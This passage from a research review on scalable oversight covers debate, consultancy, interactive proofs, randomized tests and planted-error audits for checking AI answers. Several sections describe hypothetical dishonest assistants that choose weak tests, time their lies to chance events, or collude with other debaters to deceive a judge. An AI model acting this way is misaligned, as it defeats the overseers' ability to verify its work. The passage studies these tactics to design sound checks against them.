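| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the explanations were clearly worse at catching wrong answers. The AI that wrote the explanations was told to justify each answer, so more neutral explanations might do less harm.

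These figures also give a rough idea of when to show a verdict. If people kept accepting and rejecting answers at the same rates, they would judge more answers correctly with the explanations than with the passages once more than 74% of the answers were right. This is close to the 76% from the house trial, possibly by coincidence. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the break-even point rises to 94%. An AI that is nearly always right should therefore usually show its verdict, except when it is unsure or a mistake would be serious.

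### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead without stating a verdict. In the house trial, the evidence about one house strongly favored a medium price, and everyone who saw all the evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

The risk is greater when the assistant selects evidence to suit what the user already believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the AI supplied the examples. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. People guessed the rule from 2, 4, 6 and rated their confidence, then saw a new set of numbers and guessed again, for three rounds in all. Of the 557 participants, 504 gave a final guess.

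| How the AI chose new sets | Example for the guess "goes up in twos" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess but fit the rule | 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | The AI decides | 11.8% |
| To fit both the guess and the rule | 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
| With no instructions about choosing sets | The AI decides | 5.9% |

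By default, GPT-5.1-Chat led to about a fifth as many discoveries as random examples did. It also raised people's confidence about as much as an AI instructed to be agreeable. The random group had the most dropouts, but even if every dropout had failed, about 25% of the group would have found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person can become more confident in a guess without learning anything about whether it is true. Someone who thinks that 8, 10, 12 is a random example of the hidden rule should take it as support for "goes up in twos", since a narrow rule makes that particular set more likely than a broad one does. But if the AI picked the set to match the guess, it would have shown the same set under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the set is not evidence for either.

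The second row suggests that assistants may need to do more than propose good tests. A successful falsification test would reveal a set such as 2, 8, 14, yet 86% of the people who saw such sets still failed to find the rule. They saw only two new sets, which were evidence against their guess but didn't identify the correct rule. The random sets may have worked better because their variety made it easier to see what they had in common.

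### Two answers, or part of a question

Overseers could also be shown more than one possible verdict, or only part of the question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on subjects from science to detecting deception. They focused on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. On these, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%.

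In the first method, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, but most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions. It rose by only 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. Offering a choice of verdicts therefore did little to help them catch the model's mistakes.

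In the second method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to people, and then combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are imprecise because each is based on only part of the 122 questions.

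The method made no difference on the three sets of questions about deception, because answering the model's smaller questions correctly couldn't reveal whether an AI was deceiving anyone. When people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, for example, the smaller questions were about gardening. An assistant can make the same mistake by proposing a check that is easy to run but unrelated to the claim in dispute.

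The best combination of human and AI judgments was right 69.3% of the time on the full set, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Withholding the AI's answer can't help much when people are rarely right when the AI is wrong, but a test might, because its result can give them information that neither they nor the AI had.

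### When people judge a proposed test

These studies withhold verdicts or supply evidence, but none has people run a test. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It describes a programming assistant, TiCoder, that asks the user about a test before showing any code.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognizes lowercase words joined with an underscore. The request doesn't make clear whether three joined words should count. TiCoder writes several versions of the function and several possible tests, then runs every test on every version. It picks the test that best divides the versions and asks the programmer about it, for example whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer says no, TiCoder discards the versions that accept "aa_bb_cc" and asks about another test.

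TiCoder scores each test by counting how many versions pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. A five-five split among ten versions scores 1 and a nine-one split scores 0.11, so the top-scoring test is a discriminating test.

In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether the AI's code was right, and they reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a programmer who always answered its questions correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems where the assistant's first choice of code was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

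This comes closer to comparing tests with verdicts, since the usual alternative is a list of finished programs to accept or reject. The reduced effort is also encouraging, given Miller's worry that weighing evidence would be harder work. But the computer runs these tests, and the programmer only has to say what the result should be, which is usually easy because the questions are mainly about what the programmer wants. A developer with a slow page doesn't know the cause, and has to run the test and interpret a result that may be unreliable.

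A direct trial could give developers slow pages with known faults. Some would receive a verdict, some the evidence behind it, some a proposed test, and some a verdict with a test. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) offers a way to measure reliance, having compared whether each of 17 programmers believed the finished code worked with whether it did. The trial should also vary how often the assistant is right, perhaps from 60% to 95%, because the house trial and the work of Irons and colleagues suggest that the best kind of help depends on its accuracy.

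## Can debate reduce a dispute to something a weak judge can check?

An assistant that chooses its own evidence can leave out whatever counts against its answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge (a person or a model), so each has a reason to point out what the other left out. Most debate experiments compare one kind of argument with another rather than tests with verdicts, but they are still relevant because a good debate is supposed to end in a small point that the judge can check without trusting either side.

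### How a debate narrows a claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only that system wins, and training rewards it for winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or temperatures, because each debater attacks the point most likely to decide the question.

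Another of their examples ends in a fact the judge can check. The debaters disagree about how many primes are in a long range. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. In this small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step, she must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

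| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. With a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 steps instead of four, and the judge would still check only some additions and one number. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no half with a false count to pick.

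Irving and colleagues therefore expected it to be harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false claim, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. They also made the argument mathematically. If the judge is a fast computer program *H*, Alice can win a two-statement debate about a question *q* when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

which means that she has a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever reply *y* Bob gives. A judge who sees only Alice's statement can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class known as NP. With enough turns, perfect debaters could help the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

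"AI Safety via Debate" reports only one full experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance and so could adapt its claim to the pixels already showing.

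The argument assumes that Bob knows where the lie is. If he knew only that seven was the wrong total, he couldn't tell which half to pick. Researchers saw this problem in 2020 in debates between people, where dishonest debaters built long, complicated arguments and their honest opponents could not find a short rebuttal. Irving and colleagues also warned that many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and that a debate about one piece may not show how much support they give together.

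### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept an assistant's answer is in much the same position as this judge. Consultancy is therefore the closest thing in this research to a verdict with an explanation. But researchers have often made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a less reliable adviser than most assistants.

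Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could quote from a story the judge had not read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the story from the judge, and found that training models to win debates made their judge more accurate.

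A quotation from a hidden story, like a pixel from a hidden picture, gives the judge a fact that neither debater can change. Debate helped less when the judge already had all the facts and the hard part was the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that, for tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. One-turn debate also made little difference when Jain and colleagues tried it with fact-checkers.

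### A critic helps if the judge checks the criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

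The table's third column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through its own check in a sample of the cases it judged correctly.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
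|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic often gave them something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

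Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers *and* the judge checks what the critic says. The study covered only five pairings, so this is a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone.

Judges who read a full debate did not do measurably better than those who saw only the critic's first message, and the verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap in the programming tasks. One specific objection may therefore be more useful to an overseer than a long exchange or another opinion.

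### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 507 people and ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the people in each condition started with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, one true, before and after receiving help from Claude Opus 4.5.

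People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Combining small groups' confidence-weighted votes after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return toward the average. Judging by the percentages, only about 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the difference between their final scores.

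The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Most of these models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start with a false belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this condition fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how models correct real mistakes.

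Other researchers are less optimistic about debate in general. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on debates in which two models accuse different suspects in detective stories with known solutions.

### Letting the debaters change sides

A debater who realizes the other side is right still has to keep arguing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had two models look for their crux, the disputed premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and allowed either model to change its answer.

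The procedure has four steps:

1. Two models answer a question separately, and the process continues only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and states which side has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports its confidence. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for up to five turns.
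4. A weaker judge reads the final answers and reasoning, and can accept or overrule them.

In one example, the models had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and then identify an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7 and chose 3/7. GPT-4o chose 6 and gave the calculation 3 × 7 + 3. After reading each other's reasoning, each model adopted the other's answer, and on the next turn each returned to its original answer. On the third turn both chose 3/7, and Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation left one 7 unused, which is a good crux because a judge can check it by counting.

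Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
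| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and questions. But debate is a weak baseline, since picking one of the two answers at random would score 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude, showing the judge two separate arguments worked better than letting the models talk to each other. A judge who knew which model was stronger could also have done slightly better on average by always accepting that model's answer.

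That shortcut works only if one model is usually right. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset where each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%, so the discussion helped find the right answer. The exception was the hardest set of questions, where GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

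The judge contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues show that its accuracy is approximately

P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the second term can add at most four percentage points. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed, although the published scores imply that more than a third of those answers were wrong. The method is meant to give a weak judge something easy to verify, but this judge approved nearly everything.

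Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The models' reported confidence is little help in spotting one, because it was mostly high whether they were right or wrong. With GPT-4o and Claude as the advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about three points worse for stronger ones.

The results also cover only questions where the models disagreed and one was right. If both models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the process never starts. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. Debate relies on a similar assumption if the two debaters can cooperate, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Formal guarantees against dishonest models need further conditions.

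### If the debaters could name an experiment

Irving and colleagues observed that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about why a web page is slow has a similar problem. Alice can argue that the database query is at fault and Bob that drawing the page is, but neither can prove it by argument, so the judge needs to look at the page.

Suppose the judge can run one experiment, and Alice proposes switching the query off. Bob can object that this test wouldn't show whether the query or the drawing is slow, and propose using the saved copy of the query's results instead. Each predicts whether the page will speed up, and the judge times it. An assistant working alone could have proposed the weak test without anyone objecting. Stating predictions in advance also stops the loser from changing their story, as the liar did in the digit experiment.

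The judge would still have to decide how much the result proves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI safety research, where a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one model shows about whether another is scheming. The debaters could help by stating how likely each result is under each explanation. Suppose they agree that the page speeds up 95% of the time if the query is to blame. If the drawing is to blame, Alice expects a speedup 10% of the time and Bob expects one 50% of the time. A fast page then favors the query by a likelihood ratio of 9.5 on Alice's figures but only 1.9 on Bob's. Their new crux is the test's false-pass rate, which the judge could estimate by running the test on pages known to have slow drawing.

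Existing debates rarely allow anything like this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions say that nobody has access to code execution, search or a calculator. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) comes closer by telling debaters to look for "decisive tests that flip the result if they fail" and to apply each test to both sides. But these tests are contradictions and counterexamples that the judge reads, not experiments that it runs. In one condition, Jiang and colleagues told models that if the evidence was insufficient, they should propose what would resolve the disagreement. This made almost no difference to accuracy, and nobody carried out the proposals.

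Two projects in psychology do run the experiments. They borrow from adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with rival theories jointly design an experiment to decide between them. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), language models represented three theories of how people sort things into categories. The models proposed experiments, and a program ran the one with the highest expected information gain and updated the probability of each theory. The models then criticized each other's theories in light of the result. All the data came from simulations in which one theory was true. The system always identified that theory when the simulated answers contained no random errors, but for one of the three theories it failed when more than 10% of the answers were random.

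In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to real people. Participants chose between products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Language models defended two theories of how people make such choices and designed experiments for which the theories predicted different results. The system ran each experiment online, and another model compared the results with the predictions and had the weaker theory revised. After ten experiments with 250 people, the best theory's prediction error had fallen from 0.093 to about 0.010. The system also suggested that each further increase in a rating has less effect on people, and a separate study with new participants confirmed this.

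In one simulated run, neither of the original theories was right, so a judge who had to pick one would have been wrong. Under one theory, people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, and under the second, they just count favorable ratings. The simulated choices fell between the two predictions, so the system proposed that people add up the ratings and give more weight to reliable experts, which was the rule behind the simulation.

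Neither project shows that a weak judge can supervise stronger debaters this way. Both also needed each theory to be written as a computer program, much as Yuh and colleagues' system needs equations. In the work by Jagadish and colleagues, the model that interpreted the results was normally the same one that defended the theories. Neither team compared its system with a debate that had no experiments, so how much the experiments add is unknown.

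Some disputes also have no experiment that would settle them. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a five-step procedure for rival theorists whose disagreements experiments can't readily settle, such as those about the foundations of physics. Two debaters can still look for the crux of such a disagreement, but the judge then has to decide it from their arguments alone.

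## What does a passed test prove if the model may be dishonest?

A user with a single assistant has no rival model to object to a weak test, as there would be in a debate. Suppose the assistant wrote the code that loads the images on the slow page, and training has rewarded it for getting its work approved. It could blame the database query and suggest searching the log for slow queries. In the earlier example, that search finds slow queries 70% of the time even when the images are at fault. If the assistant has already read the log, it has seen whether there are any to find this time.

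A passed test is good evidence only if the overseer can put an upper limit on its false-pass rate that holds whatever the model does. Training can't remove the need for such a limit. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that reports what its evaluators would judge to be true can get the same rewards as one that reports what it believes. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest models are likely.

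### Proof by questioning

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover tries to convince a checker with much less computing power.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give an example with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that the networks differ in more than their labels. The checker secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks do differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so even a powerful prover can only guess. A false claim would therefore have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten such questions. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, because a prover making a false claim has no way to work out the checker's secret choice.

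In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt interactive proofs to a person questioning an AI model. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details needed, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

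The person also has a limited number of rounds, since people get tired, and rejects the claim if the rounds run out. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean the claim is false. The person can ask the model to explain something, but the explanation uses a round and adds no evidence.

### Soundness and completeness

An interactive proof needs two guarantees. Soundness limits how often the checker accepts a false claim, and completeness ensures that the checker usually accepts a true one. Classical theory assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop that assumption and use three numbers:

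- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, whatever the model answers.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person performs a check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this limit. The result is an e-value, so if the person accepts only when it reaches 1/*δ*, then

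P(accepting a false claim) ≤ *δ*

For a true claim that needs *n* passed checks, with the same *a* and *c* in each round,

P(accepting a true claim) ≥ (*a* × *c*)ⁿ

because it is enough for every answer and every check to go right.

The soundness guarantee applies even to a dishonest model, as long as *c* holds when the model is trying to confuse the person. A success rate measured with helpful models may be too high. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) found that AI verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

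The completeness guarantee holds only if the model is honest and good at supplying proofs. Shu and colleagues gave models 100 true claims to prove to a computer program, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 62 on average. In some of its failures, it found the right method but made mistakes carrying it out, so a checker who rejected those claims would have rejected true ones.

### A schedule with one conflict

In the main example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer turns the claim into a complete list of requirements, for example, that sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organizer draws a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the schedule breaks that requirement, the check fails whatever the model says.

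Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. A random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. The probability of missing it *n* times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59. The organizer needs 59 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%.

If the organizer performs each check correctly only 99% of the time, the limit on the false-pass rate rises from 0.95 to 0.9505, and the review needs 60 passes. A true claim must also pass all 60 checks, so if every error makes a good requirement look broken, the organizer accepts a true claim only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

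Most of that loss comes from rejecting the schedule after a single failed check. If the organizer repeated each failed check before rejecting, they would accept a true claim about 99% of the time while still requiring 60 passes, assuming the slips are independent. Checking all 20 requirements once would be simpler. A false claim would then be accepted only if the organizer slipped on the broken requirement, which happens at most 1% of the time. A true claim would be accepted at least 82% of the time, even without repeating failed checks.

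Random checks save work only when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate that random checking takes 332 passes when there are 100 requirements and a person is right 90% of the time.

### Making a small error easy to find

Freivalds' check, published in 1977, shows how a better test can solve this problem. A model is given two matrices, or grids of numbers, to multiply and outputs a third as their product. The checker adds together a random selection of the output's columns and compares the total with the correct one, which it can compute from the original matrices using much less arithmetic than the full multiplication.

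Suppose the correct result has columns (4, 10) and (4, 8), but the model gives the second as (4, 9). The checker tosses a coin for each column to decide whether to include it.

| Columns included | Correct total | Model's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| First | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| Second | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fail |
| Both | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fail |

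A wrong result passes the check at most half the time, no matter how large the matrices are or how few entries are wrong. If the checker is right 99% of the time, that limit rises to 0.505. If a claim must pass all five of five checks to be accepted, a false claim is accepted at most 0.505⁵ of the time, or about 3%, and a true claim about 95% of the time.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare this with having a person multiply two 20-by-20 matrices directly. They assume the person would be right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result. Under similar assumptions, five Freivalds checks keep this risk below 5% and accept at least 90% of true claims. Four checks would miss the 5% target, and six would miss the 90% target. These reliability figures are assumptions, not measurements, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat easier than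 assumed.

Some claims are easy to check because they stay true even if a few of the judgments behind them are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single untrusted model can prove such claims to a checker who consults only a few human judgments. Suppose a model labels 6,000 of 10,000 customer comments as complaints and claims that most of the comments are complaints. If that claim is false, at least 1,000 of the labels are wrong, so checking a random label exposes an error at least 10% of the time. A false claim would therefore pass 29 random checks less than 5% of the time. The same number of checks would be enough for a million comments if the model labeled 60% of them as complaints.

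The method doesn't help with a claim such as "none of these comments contains a threat," since a single threatening comment would make it false. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that when a result depends on every judgment, the checker may have to verify nearly all of them.

### Who should choose the test

In the schedule and matrix examples, each check is picked at random after the model has committed to its answer. Who picks the test matters just as much for the slow page. Suppose the images are slowing the page, but the assistant blames the query and lists four tests. Its false claim would pass a check that the page uses the database every time, and the log search 70% of the time. It would pass each of the other two tests, switching the query off and loading a saved copy of its results, 10% of the time. If the assistant picks the test, the false claim can pass 100% of the time. A random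 pick lowers that to 47.5%, and an overseer who recognizes a good test can lower it to 10%.

A model can therefore list possible tests, but the overseer should choose which to run, or pick at random. This works only if the list includes a test that could expose the false claim, and a dishonest model could list only useless ones. The conference organizer avoids this problem by writing the list. On other tasks, an overseer could add tests or ask a different model for more.

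The overseer can still follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc suggest reserving a fixed share of the checks for random draws and using the rest for these follow-ups. But only the random draws provide guaranteed evidence. In their schedule with 100 requirements, drawing only one check in five at random raises the number of passes needed from 332 to 1,663.

The model should not get unlimited attempts, because the soundness guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If each independent review has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, a model that submits ten different false claims has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

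A passing test can prove little when a coding agent chose the test itself. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built software features in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents had a passing test of their own for about 77% of correct stages and 70% of faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

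Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that agents were not much better at reviewing finished code: they were right 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct. An outside check helped more. Agents working alone completed an average of 51% of projects with 20 consecutive requests. They completed 59% when the researchers told them each time a request failed verification and let them attempt one repair. Neither study found that the agents chose weak tests in order to deceive anyone, and an agent trying to deceive could choose even weaker ones.

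### Claims with no known limit

For most claims about the world, nobody can calculate the highest false-pass rate. The claim that the query is slowing the page is either true or false, but a developer can't list everything else that might slow the page. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also exclude matters of taste, contested judgments and questions where the evidence isn't available. When a person can check a claim against a source, the guarantee still doesn't cover whether the source is right.

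A test's average false-pass rate doesn't limit how often a dishonest assistant's lies will pass. Suppose the switch test's 10% false-pass rate comes entirely from chance drops in traffic. An assistant that can predict these drops can falsely blame the query only when one is about to happen, and all of its lies will pass.

The developer can prevent this by randomizing the test, for example by picking five of the next ten minutes at random and switching the query off only during those. There are 252 ways to pick five minutes out of ten. If switching off the query has no effect on the loading time, the chance that those five are the five fastest is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. This holds however traffic varies, as long as the assistant can't see the choice in advance or affect the loading times.

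Randomizing doesn't protect against a flaw that is present every time. If slow drawing is the real cause, the page will still speed up in the five chosen minutes. The developer would have shown that the switch makes a difference, but not why.

### Estimating the rate with planted errors

An overseer who can't calculate a false-pass rate could estimate it by planting errors and counting how many the checks miss, as researchers could when training an assistant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors to measure how well human reviewers detect a particular kind of error, and compares this to testing nuclear reactor staff with simulated emergencies. By the same arithmetic as for the schedule, if the checks catch every one of 59 randomly chosen errors of one kind, the overseer can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate for that kind is below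 5%.

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), automated checks and a code review stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific software. By the same reasoning, this result is consistent with a false-pass rate of up to about 7%. The test also favored the AI reviewer, because 11 of the defects came from objections it had raised in earlier work.

Other planted errors were harder to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the reviewers found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. This is worrying because a dishonest model can also mislead by leaving something out.

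Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that checks an AI model's answers to questions about databases and withholds the ones it rates as unreliable. When they planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, the system withheld 70% to 100% of each kind. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers, along with 35.7% of its correct ones. Correct answers were therefore only 1.14 times as likely to get through as the model's own wrong answers (64% versus 56%). An overseer who judged the system by the planted errors would have greatly overestimated how well it catches real ones.

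### Questioning without fixed checks

An overseer could also skip the prescribed checks and let a second model question the first. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried this with multiple-choice questions. One model defended an answer with a list of smaller claims, and a verifier model could accept it, reject it or challenge its weakest point. They acknowledge that this setup lacks the guarantees of interactive proofs, since the verifier can miss errors or reject good arguments.

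*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reanalyzes those results. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the model's initial answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set that covers more subjects.

| Model and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
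| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 12 |
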